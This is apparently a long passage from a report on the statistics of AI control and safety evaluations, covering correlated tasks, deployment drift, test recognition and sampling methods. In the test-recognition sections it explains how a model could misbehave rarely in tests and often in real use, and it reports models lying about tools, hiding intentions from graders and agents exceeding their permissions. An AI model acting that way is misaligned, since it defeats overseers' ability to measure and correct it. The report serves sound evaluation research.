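Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how often such intervals contain the true score by simulating tens of thousands of small tests whose true scores were known. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples.) With 100 independent questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. Clustered standard errors also failed when data were scarce. Of the methods they tried on grouped questions, only a Bayesian one that modelled the groups was accurate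 at every sample size.

The normal approximation also fails when every result is the same. The standard error is then zero, so the interval has zero width, as if the evaluators were certain. Clustering the standard errors doesn't fix this. The problem matters especially for control evaluations, where evaluators hope to see no successful attacks. For ungrouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions. If each environment counts as one trial, both intervals have roughly the same upper limit.

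| Method for the 20-environment example | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| Exact, 1,000 independent tasks | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| Clustered standard error with a bell curve | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Exact, one environment in 20 | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Wilson, one environment in 20 | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Bayesian with a uniform prior, one in 20 | 1.2% to 23.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works well with thousands of questions, but their simulated models were equally likely to have any score from 0% to 100%. Attacks on good safeguards should have success rates near the bottom of that range, and the approximation can fail even with many tasks if few attacks succeed. If the true success rate is 0.1%, a test of 1,000 independent tasks has a 37% chance of no successes, in which case the approximation gives a zero-width interval.

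### How strongly are real test tasks linked?

A ρ of 1 is an extreme case. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured ρ on two established AI tests. The first consists of school mathematics problems made from templates, with new names and numbers filled in each time. For a small mathematics model, ρ between problems from the same template was about 0.74. The second, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. For a typical AI system, ρ between tasks from the same repository was about 0.037.

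For the mathematics test, Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from the full set. The score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from draw to draw when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. Confidence intervals that ignored the templates stayed about the same width, so with ten templates a nominal 95% interval contained the true score just 51% of the time.

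Correlation between tasks mattered much less in the programming test. Forty tasks from two repositories provided about as much evidence as 26 tasks drawn at random. Forty tasks spread over eight repositories provided slightly more evidence than 40 drawn at random, because only ten repositories were large enough to use and the sample covered most of them.

Repositories are the closer comparison for a control evaluation of coding agents. At a ρ of 0.037, 1,000 tasks from 20 environments would be equivalent to about 355 independent ones, a substantial loss but much smaller than the drop to 20. However, Qiu measured whether systems solved programming tasks. Whether sabotage goes unnoticed may depend much more on features shared across an environment, such as permissions or logging, so ρ could be far higher.

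A developer can't estimate ρ well from a test with few groups. When Qiu estimated uncertainty from tests covering only two repositories, the 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With one repository they never did, because a single repository can't show how repositories differ. Intervals based on earlier systems' results on the same tasks contained the true score 94% to 95% of the time. Even three earlier systems were enough to plan a test for a typical new one, although ρ varied between systems. A developer could use results from its past control evaluations in the same way if the attacks and safeguards are similar.

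Repeated attempts at the same task also form a group, and their results are often strongly correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of one item by the same language model carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings only from 1.116 to 1.123.

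Kaur gives an example of how this can confuse a safety report. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response from its Claude 2 model that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the company sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. The published figure is a rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses. Kaur examined nine such disclosures from AI companies and found none that described the dependence between results.

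The same caution applies to human red teams. In Kaur's view, an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, has run one trial. To run a second, the evaluators would have to start again with a different expert or a fresh random seed, and share nothing from the first trial.

### Many failures or none

In deployment, correlation can be good or bad for the developer. Suppose the system attacks on 1,000 tasks, and the safeguards have a 0.1% chance of missing each attack. If the tasks are independent, the chance that the safeguards miss at least one attack is 63%. If the tasks are perfectly correlated, there is a 0.1% chance that the safeguards miss all 1,000 attacks and a 99.9% chance that they miss none. The expected number of missed attacks is one either way.

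| How the 1,000 tasks are linked | Chance of at least one failure | Failures in each group that fails | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 groups of 50, perfectly correlated within each | 2% | 50 | 1 |
| All perfectly correlated | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |

Which row is worst depends on how the harm adds up. If every failure does the same damage regardless of the others, the expected harm is the same in all three rows. If a single failure is enough to cause the full harm, as with the theft of a model's weights, independence is worst by a wide margin, and correlation makes the developer safer.

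The order reverses when many failures together do more damage than the same number spread out. A company might be able to repair one corrupted system but not a thousand at once. If serious harm requires at least ten failures, its chance is about one in ten million when the tasks are independent and one in 1,000 when they are perfectly correlated. If harm instead grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm is about 2 units for independent tasks and 1,000 for perfectly correlated ones.

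A developer who looks only at the expected number of failures, or only at the chance of at least one failure, would miss this difference. The perfectly correlated deployment even looks best on the second measure.

Correlation also affects how much warning the developer gets. Independent failures tend to appear one at a time, which may give the developer a chance to respond. Perfectly correlated failures happen all at once, without that warning, and a test of the same linked tasks would almost certainly have found no failures.

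### Passing any number of linked tests

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what a long run of tests without a failure shows about software reliability when the tests may be correlated. It considers software that acts only when needed, such as the protection system of a nuclear power station. At Britain's Sizewell B station, for example, the target for a backup safety system was at most one failure per 10,000 demands. If tests are independent, about 46,000 tests without a failure would establish this with 99% confidence.

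They describe the links with a model that Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It treats the tests as a sequence and has two parameters:

- the frequency *x*, the chance that any given test fails;
- the dependence λ (lambda), the chance that a failure is followed immediately by another.

If λ equals *x*, the test results are independent. If λ is larger, failures and successes both come in runs. If it is smaller, the results tend to alternate.

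The two parameters also fix the chance *q* that a success is followed by a failure. Since the overall rate has to stay at *x*, we need *x* = *x*λ + (1−*x*)*q*, which gives *q* = (1−λ)*x*/(1−*x*). A clean record of *n* tests requires a success at the start and then *n*−1 steps from one success to the next, so its probability is

(1 − *x*) × (1 − *q*)^(*n*−1).

Suppose a system fails on one test in 1,000, ten times the Sizewell limit, and undergoes 10,000 tests.

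| Dependence λ | Average length of a run of failures | Chance of passing all 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 | 0.0045% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 | unending | 99.9% |

The failure rate is the same in every row, so when failures come in runs of ten, the runs have to be ten times rarer. The test is then about as likely to miss them as a test of 1,000 independent tasks would be. When λ is 1, every result is the same as the first, so an unreliable system passes with probability 1−*x*, however many tests are added.

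Salako and Zhao give ordinary reasons why test results might be perfectly dependent. The test cases may all be unusually easy, or the procedure that checks the answers may be faulty and miss every failure. In a control evaluation, a substitute model that is too weak to attack well would have the same effect, since thousands of failed attacks would all have the same cause.

### Why confidence can rise and then fall

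An assessor usually doesn't know whether the tests are linked. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of *x* and λ, and updates it on the test results. But few people can justify an exact probability for every value. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only a few statements they can defend, then reports the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those statements would give.

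Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who slightly doubts that test results are independent, giving a 5% chance to positive correlation and a 5% chance to negative correlation. If every test succeeds, the conservative confidence that the system meets its target at first grows almost as fast as it would under independence, but then it slows, peaks and falls towards zero. The doubt about negative correlation has no visible effect, because a long run of successes is evidence against alternating results.

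A simpler version of the calculation, from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a companion paper by the same two researchers, makes the reason easier to see. The assessor is 75% confident that the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to know whether it fails at most once in 10,000. Add a 5% chance of positive correlation, and leave out negative correlation. The least favourable prior then puts all the probability on three possibilities:

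- 75% on a good system that fails once in 100,000 demands, with independent tests;
- 20% on a bad system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000, with independent tests;
- 5% on an equally bad system whose tests are perfectly correlated.

The first tens of thousands of successes nearly rule out the bad system with independent tests, so confidence that the system is good rises. But the good system has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 independent tests. The bad system with linked tests has a 99.99% chance of passing the same number, so it becomes the better explanation as the clean record grows.

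| Tests without a failure | Confidence if independence is certain | 5% doubt, least favourable prior | 5% doubt, same for good and bad systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 87% |
| 35,000 | 98.6% | 90% | 96% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 96% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.07% | 75% |

With the least favourable prior, confidence peaks at about 90%, so an assessor who needs 95% can't reach that level with clean tests alone, however many there are.

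### How much depends on the worst case

Confidence falls towards zero because of the severe assumption that only a bad system could have linked tests. Easy test cases or a faulty checking procedure could equally affect tests of a good system. The last column of the table therefore gives both kinds of system the same 5% chance of perfectly correlated tests. As clean results accumulate, confidence then rises to about 97% before it gradually returns to its starting point of 75%. An endless clean record suggests that the tests were linked, and linked tests provide almost no evidence about the system, so the assessor is left with the original opinion.

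Lower confidence does not mean that failure is imminent. In the Klotz model, a system with perfectly correlated tests never fails after its first success, as long as the correlation lasts. The doubt is about the underlying rate *x*, which matters again if deployment breaks the correlation, for example because the real attacker is stronger than the substitute used in testing. Salako and Zhao leave open whether other measures, such as the chance that the system will operate without failures in future, are more or less sensitive to doubts about independence.

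Their companion paper also finds cases where assuming independence has "little to no" effect on how conservative the assessment is. One important condition is that the system might have no faults at all, as a simple nuclear protection system might. A fault-free system passes every test, so a clean record can't count against it. If the assessor gives a 70% chance that the system has no faults and a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated, confidence rises steadily towards a limit of about 93%.

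If a system can't be free of faults, the bound on its failure rate can be extremely sensitive to doubt about whether the tests are independent. In one example with 100,000 tests and no failures, the 99% upper bound is about 0.005% if the tests are certain to be independent. A 0.35% chance that they are positively correlated raises the bound to 10%, about 2,000 times higher. Salako and Zhao don't expect self-driving software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. Safeguards that use one AI model to monitor another do too, so their developers can't assume that a fault-free system is possible.

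A few failures can help, because a mix of successes and failures rules out perfect correlation, in which every result would be the same. With such a mix, confidence in the companion paper's driving example eventually approaches certainty as successes accumulate. But each failure greatly increases the number of tests needed, and consecutive failures increase it further.

The 20-environment example is such a mixture, since the safeguards failed on 50 tasks and held on 950. One cause can't have decided all 1,000 results, but one may still have decided all 50 within an environment. Whether the Klotz model detects this depends on the order of the tests. If the evaluators finish one environment before starting the next, the 50 failures come in a row and 49 of them are followed by another, which suggests a λ of 0.98. If they shuffle the tasks, a failure is followed by another only about 5% of the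 time, the same as the overall failure rate, so the results look independent. The model links each test only to the one before it, so evaluators also need to record which environment each task came from.

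## How far does real work drift from the tested tasks?

Even after correcting for linked tasks, a developer knows only about tasks like those in the test. Statisticians call a difference between the tested cases and later ones distribution shift. If deployment brings familiar kinds of task in new proportions, the developer can correct the estimate with simple arithmetic. But deployment may also bring tasks, tools or permissions that the test never included, and the test provides no data on those. A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test, even if the tasks stay the same.

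### A changed mix of familiar tasks

The mix of tasks can change within months. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model sorted the sessions by what the user was trying to do. The shares in the table come from that study, but the attack success rates are invented.

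| Kind of session | Share in October | Share in April | Weight | Attack success rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% | 0.58 | 2% |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% | 1.5 | 10% |
| Writing and data analysis | about 10% | about 20% | 2 | 4% |
| Everything else | 43% | 40% | 0.93 | 3% |

A control evaluation with October's mix would measure an average success rate of 3.75%. To estimate April's rate, the developer weights each test task by dividing its kind's share of deployment by that kind's share of the test. Tasks that involve operating software get a weight of 21/14, or 1.5. The weighted average is 4.48%, about a fifth higher, although no kind of task has become easier to attack.

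Reweighting costs precision, because the heavily weighted tasks come to dominate the result. The usual approximation for the effective sample size is

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

For 1,000 test tasks in October's proportions, Σ*w* is 1,000 and Σ*w*² is about 1,197, so the effective sample size is about 836 equally weighted tasks. The loss is much larger if the test included few tasks of a kind that later becomes common. If only 10 of the 1,000 tasks had involved operating software, each would need a weight of 21, and the effective sample size would fall to about 198.

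Even an effective sample size of 198 is too high if no attack succeeded. By the rule of three, 198 failed attacks would put the success rate below about 1.5%. But ten failed attacks on tasks that involve operating software are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% on such tasks. These tasks make up 21% of the work, so they alone could raise the overall rate to 5.4%. The formula for effective sample size uses only the weights, so it works poorly when most of the risk may lie in the most heavily weighted tasks.

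Reweighting also assumes that the success rate within each kind of task stays the same, which Anthropic's data give some reason to doubt. The company estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace. Between October and April, the estimated value of a typical session rose by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it. A repair in April was therefore probably a different sort of job from a repair in October, and perhaps one with more opportunities for attack. Finer categories would capture some of this change but leave fewer test tasks in each.

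### Tasks that the test never contained

Reweighting the test results cannot correct for a kind of task that is missing from the test. Calculating its weight would mean dividing by its share of the test, which is zero, and there would be no results to apply the weight to.

In the 20-environment example, the measured success rate was 5%. If a new, untested kind of task becomes 10% of the work and the other 90% keeps its rate, the old work contributes 4.5 percentage points to the overall rate. The overall rate is then 4.5% if attacks never succeed on the new tasks and 14.5% if they always do. Testing a hundred times as many of the old tasks would not narrow this range. A selective attacker that recognised the new tasks could attack only there, and its success rate could then be anything from 0 to 100%.

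New permissions can also make real work drift from the tested tasks, even when the work looks the same. If an agent that tidies code gains the right to publish it without review, its tasks still fall under the same topics, but its attacks have a different chance of success. Test results from before the change then apply to a different kind of task.

The total variation distance measures how far apart two mixes are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. For the four kinds of session above, that is half of 14 + 7 + 10 + 3, or 17 percentage points. Matching April's mix would therefore require replacing at least 17% of the October sessions.

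*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the total variation distance to study agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools. Any average score between 0 and 1 can differ between test and deployment by at most this distance. The change is largest if attacks cannot succeed on the tasks that disappear and are certain to succeed on their replacements.

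This bound is loose for small risks. If a test correctly measures a success rate of 0.1% and the deployment is only 1% away, the true rate in deployment can be anything from zero to 1.1%, eleven times the measured rate. A developer who wants to rely on a risk estimate of 0.1% therefore needs either a much closer match between test and deployment or a reason to think that the new tasks aren't especially dangerous.

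The bound can be much tighter if the success rates of all tasks lie within a known range. The average can then change by at most the width of that range multiplied by the distance. In the table, the rates run from 2% to 10%, so at a distance of 17%, the average can change by at most about 1.4 percentage points. The actual change was 0.7 points. However, nobody knows the range for untested tasks.

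It also takes a lot of data to show that two task mixes are close. Cai and colleagues propose sorting tasks into fixed categories and comparing how often each category occurs. With 20 categories, their formula requires about 517,000 tasks from the test and as many from deployment to measure the distance between the mixes to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The formula is conservative, so fewer tasks might be enough. But they also have to add a margin for differences in success rate within a category, and a margin of even one percentage point would be ten times as large as a risk of 0.1%.

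### Forecasts checked against real use

These bounds describe what could happen, and the usual error may be far smaller. OpenAI has measured it for ordinary misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used past conversations to forecast how a new model would behave:

1. They sampled conversations from an earlier model's deployment and cut each one off after a user's message.
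2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. Another model checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or inventing the results of a search.
4. After the release, the same checks on real conversations showed how accurate the forecast had been.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time.

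A high correlation is easier to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation. Using the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, as the prediction gives about 0.87. The table shows five of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
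|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, while a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only about three.

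Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict rates better than assuming they stayed unchanged. The result did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. The 8 of 11 is weaker evidence than it seems, because selecting categories that turned out to change puts a forecast of no change at a disadvantage. A developer also can't know in advance which categories will change that much.

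The simulation did better in a second comparison, against forecasts from prompts in OpenAI's usual tests that had made earlier models misbehave. It beat these forecasts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmation. They had improved the simulation after the release of GPT-5.4, though before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, and they corrected errors in both comparison forecasts afterwards.

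### Changed traffic or an imperfect simulation?

A forecast could be wrong because users' requests changed or because the simulation doesn't match the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. The traffic is the same in this case, so any difference between GPT-5.4's simulated and real behaviour has to come from the simulation. The difference between simulations on old conversations and on these new ones shows the effect of changed traffic.

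The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves real users. They say they have since fixed it. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This remaining error can also run in the opposite direction from the simulation error and partly cancel it.

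This is good evidence that the mix of ordinary chats changed little between two consecutive releases in ways that mattered for these categories. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the main study left out OpenAI's coding agent Codex, as well as business accounts, access through other companies' software and conversations with attached files.

Rates also changed while the same model stayed in use. For the median category, rates varied more between weeks within one deployment than from one release to the next, although the reverse was true for the most changeable categories. OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the models during these periods, so users' requests may not explain all of the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but they now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

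Older conversations gave worse forecasts. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and actual rates. The errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agents' work as in the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations the study used had at most two user messages, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work. A control evaluation built from old or simple tasks could be similarly misleading.

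Williams and colleagues also simulated coding agents, using about 120,000 records of work by Codex inside OpenAI. Another model simulated the tool responses, using the original record and a copy of the code, because a model under test should not act on live systems. When a third model tried to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4's simulated misbehaviour rates were also close to its real ones. But that check used GPT-5.4's own past work, so it shows that the simulation was realistic but not how well it would predict misbehaviour in a deployment where the work had changed.

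### From common misbehaviour to rare sabotage

A method that can forecast common misbehaviour may not be able to forecast deliberate sabotage. Most of the 20 categories occurred at least several times per 100,000 replies, whereas one successful act of sabotage in a whole deployment might be too many. OpenAI says the lowest rate its experiments could measure was about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues say that if a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, it would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.

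The method also depends on recognising misbehaviour. The graders often read the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. A model attempting sabotage has a reason to hide its intentions, while a model that uses its browser as a calculator usually doesn't. A grader that misses well-hidden sabotage would miss it both before and after the release, so the forecast and the measured rate would agree closely even though both were wrong.

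The study also doesn't cover large changes in what a system can do. Williams and colleagues say that their results "should not be read as evidence of robustness" to step changes in models' tools and options. If a new model can send payments and its predecessor could not, the old conversations contain few requests for payments and no opportunities to misdirect one. Jones and colleagues' forecasts from the worst test results have the same limitation.

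### Systems that recognise tests

Reweighting can't correct for a system that recognises tests. The system may behave differently in deployment even when the tasks match perfectly, so a developer who compares only the tasks would see no shift.

Tests are often easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

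However, the simulated conversations came from GPT-5.2's own deployment. Before a release, a new model has to continue conversations that an older one began, and these may carry traces of the older model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that models' judgements of whether a conversation was real use depended partly on which model had written the replies. Conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most like real use to every model that judged them. The effect remained even after the judging model rewrote the last nine messages.

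Li and colleagues also measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use across 746 records. The chance that a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the commercial models, the newest in each family did best.

Even imperfect recognition of tests can badly distort their results. Suppose a model's suspicion scores for tests and real conversations follow two bell curves of equal width, and the model misbehaves only when its suspicion is below a threshold. A model that scores 89% at telling the two apart could set the threshold so that it misbehaved in only 1% of tests but in 28% of real conversations. A model that scores 76% could misbehave in about 9% of real conversations with the same 1% rate in tests.

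In the two groups of alignment tests that Williams and colleagues examined, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a possible test of its alignment in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. However, a model may be able to recognise a test without thinking about it unprompted. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares how often the model Beam mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in real use, warns that a model that never mentions it may still be aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts to some extent.

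There is also some evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers suppressed that reasoning. A model could also behave worse in a test if it believes its actions have no real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats detecting a test and changing safety behaviour as separate questions, and argues that safety claims should specify which form of awareness they measure.

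Because the model in a control evaluation attacks on instruction, recognition matters less for the success rate than for an estimate of how often the deployed system would attack. If that estimate is too low by a factor of 28, the expected number of successful attacks is too low by the same factor, even if the success rate is accurate.

### Drift that success causes

A good safety record can cause drift. Users who see a system work for months without trouble have reason to give it harder tasks, more access and less supervision. These changes move the deployment away from the conditions that produced the record.

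In 2026, users gave agents much longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies the use of Codex, which OpenAI designed for programming but now also offers for other office work. In the first half of the year, the number of active users grew more than fivefold. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold, reaching 25.6% by May, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). A model estimated these task lengths from a small sample of users, so OpenAI treats them as a rough guide.

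The kinds of user and the amount of access also changed. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of individual Codex users who weren't software developers grew 137-fold. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that Codex can connect to users' email, calendars, documents and messaging apps, and that more than 60% of users ran several tasks at once at some point in the day, up from less than half in mid-April. A 2025 control evaluation that covered one programming task at a time would have missed much of this.

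People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In a study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Suppose, with invented rates, that an attack succeeds 1% of the time when a person approves each step and 5% of the time when nobody does. Raising the share of sessions without step-by-step approval from 20% to 40% would then increase the average success rate from 1.8% to 2.6%, with the same model and tasks.

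The closest evidence that success leads to less supervision comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A better model could explain both changes, because it would also need less correction.

These studies show that the work changed, but they don't show how much of the change came from trust. In the Claude Code study, experienced users interrupted the tool in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that many had replaced step-by-step approval with a different kind of supervision. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled to over 45 minutes between October and January, but then became somewhat shorter. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. The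 growth in Codex tasks may also come from better models, new features and a different group of users.

Permissions can outlast the purpose for which a user granted them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes 44 cases in which an agent's authority exceeded what the user had intended. In 28 of them, a more autonomous agent carried its access or authority into later activities outside the original scope. The other 16 involved less autonomous agents, which usually disclosed material that the permission didn't cover. These cases show that access can spread without anyone deciding to expand it, although a collection of incidents can't establish how often this happens.

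Cai and colleagues include this feedback in their theory by letting the mix of tasks depend on which agent is in use. A test on the old mix then guarantees an improvement only if the measured gain stays positive after subtracting a bound on how far the new agent will shift the mix. The developer needs that bound before adopting the agent, so it can't come from data collected after the work has changed.

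## How can risk be estimated without identical, independent tasks?

A developer can still estimate risk when tasks differ, come in groups or change after the test. Each method for doing this relies on some other assumption, and most need more tests or more knowledge of the deployment.

### Stratified sampling

A stratum is a group of similar tasks, such as those from one software environment, that evaluators sample and report separately. Let *W*_*h* be stratum *h*'s share of the deployment and *p̂*_*h* the success rate among its test tasks. The estimate for the whole deployment is the weighted sum

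*p̂* = Σ *W*_*h* *p̂*_*h*.

If the test has *n*_*h* independent tasks from each stratum, the variance of this estimate is Σ *W*_*h*² *p*_*h*(1−*p*_*h*)/*n*_*h*.

With this method, the test and deployment need not have the same mix of tasks, so evaluators can take plenty of tasks from a rare stratum. But they must know each stratum's share of the deployment and sample at random within each stratum. In the 20-environment example, the estimate is 5% if all environments have equal shares. If the vulnerable environment made up 10% of the work, the same results would give an estimate of 10%.

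In that example, all the results within each environment agree, so the usual variance estimate is zero and the resulting interval has zero width. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) avoids such intervals in its tests of language models. It first calculates bounds that hold simultaneously for all the strata, then finds the range of overall scores those bounds allow.

The average is most precise when the number of tests in each stratum is proportional to *W*_*h*√(*p*_*h*(1−*p*_*h*)), a rule called Neyman allocation. *ReLE* (2026), a system for testing Chinese language models, estimates the variances from a pilot sample of 5% of each stratum, then concentrates on the strata whose results vary most.

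The savings are often small. With April's mix of Claude Code sessions and the invented success rates from the previous section, Neyman allocation would need about 9% fewer tests than random sampling for the same precision. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculated a saving of up to 12.9% of human reviews. For student essays, *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) found that the best allocation was only modestly better than a proportional one, probably because the most variable strata were small and had little effect on the average.

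A small stratum can matter greatly for safety, but Neyman allocation can neglect it. If a stratum has no successes in the pilot, its estimated variance is zero and it gets no further tests.

### A bound for the worst environment

For any one of the 19 environments with no successful attacks, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 6%. But each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so among 20 separate bounds, at least one is quite likely to be wrong.

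To make all 20 bounds hold at once with 95% confidence, the developer can allow each a 0.25% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is never more than the sum of the individual chances, even if the environments are linked. This method, the Bonferroni correction, raises the bound for each clean environment to 1 − 0.0025^(1/50), or about 11%. The same calculation puts the vulnerable environment's success rate at 89% or more.

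The 19 clean environments can't all have success rates near the 11% limit. If each had a rate of 11%, the chance of 950 failed attacks in a row would be about 4 in 10^50. The pooled test showed that their average success rate is below about 0.3%. The developer should use 0.3% for questions about the average across the clean environments and 11% for questions about whichever is worst.

Lowering the joint bound to 1% would require about 600 failed attacks in each environment, or 12,000 in all, whereas a 1% bound on the overall average would require only about 300 in total. The calculation also assumes independence within each environment. If the 50 tasks were really ten groups of five near-copies, the joint bound would be about 45%. Neither bound covers environments that the evaluators left out.

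### Importance sampling

Importance sampling deliberately overrepresents dangerous cases and then corrects for having done so. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of task *x* in deployment and *Q*(*x*) its probability in the test. If *h*(*x*) is the harm from an attack on the task, the estimate from *n* test tasks is

(1/*n*) Σ *h*(*x*_*i*) × *P*(*x*_*i*)/*Q*(*x*_*i*).

Each task's result is weighted by *P*/*Q*, so a task that is a thousand times as common in the test as in deployment counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate is correct on average as long as the test could include every task on which harm is possible.

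In the earlier example of unequal harm, one task in 10,000 was highly dangerous, the expected harm was 0.91 units per attack, and most random tests of 1,000 tasks contained no dangerous task. Suppose instead that half the test tasks are dangerous. Each dangerous task then gets a weight of 0.0002, and each ordinary task gets a weight of about 2. The expected estimate is still 0.91, but its standard error falls from 3 units to about 0.03. Random sampling would need about 9,000 times as many tasks to be equally precise.

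Importance sampling doesn't require the test to resemble the deployment, but evaluators have to know how much the two differ. If they assumed that dangerous tasks made up one in 10,000 deployment tasks when the true share was one in 1,000, their risk estimate would be about ten times too low, however many tasks they tested.

### Importance sampling for self-driving cars

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied the method to a simulated car among five others on about two kilometres of Californian highway. They learned the ordinary behaviour of the other drivers from recorded traffic, then used the cross-entropy method to find a better sampling distribution:

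1. Draw traffic scenarios from the current distribution, starting with ordinary traffic.
2. Select the most dangerous ones, for example the 1% in which the car came closest in time to a collision.
3. Shift the distribution towards those scenarios, and repeat.
4. Draw a final sample from the resulting distribution and weight each scenario by *P*/*Q*.

In scenarios drawn from the resulting distribution, other vehicles boxed the car in, and those behind it drove 20% faster. This sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. Combined with a fast simulator, it made testing 10 to 300 times faster than driving on real roads for each processor used.

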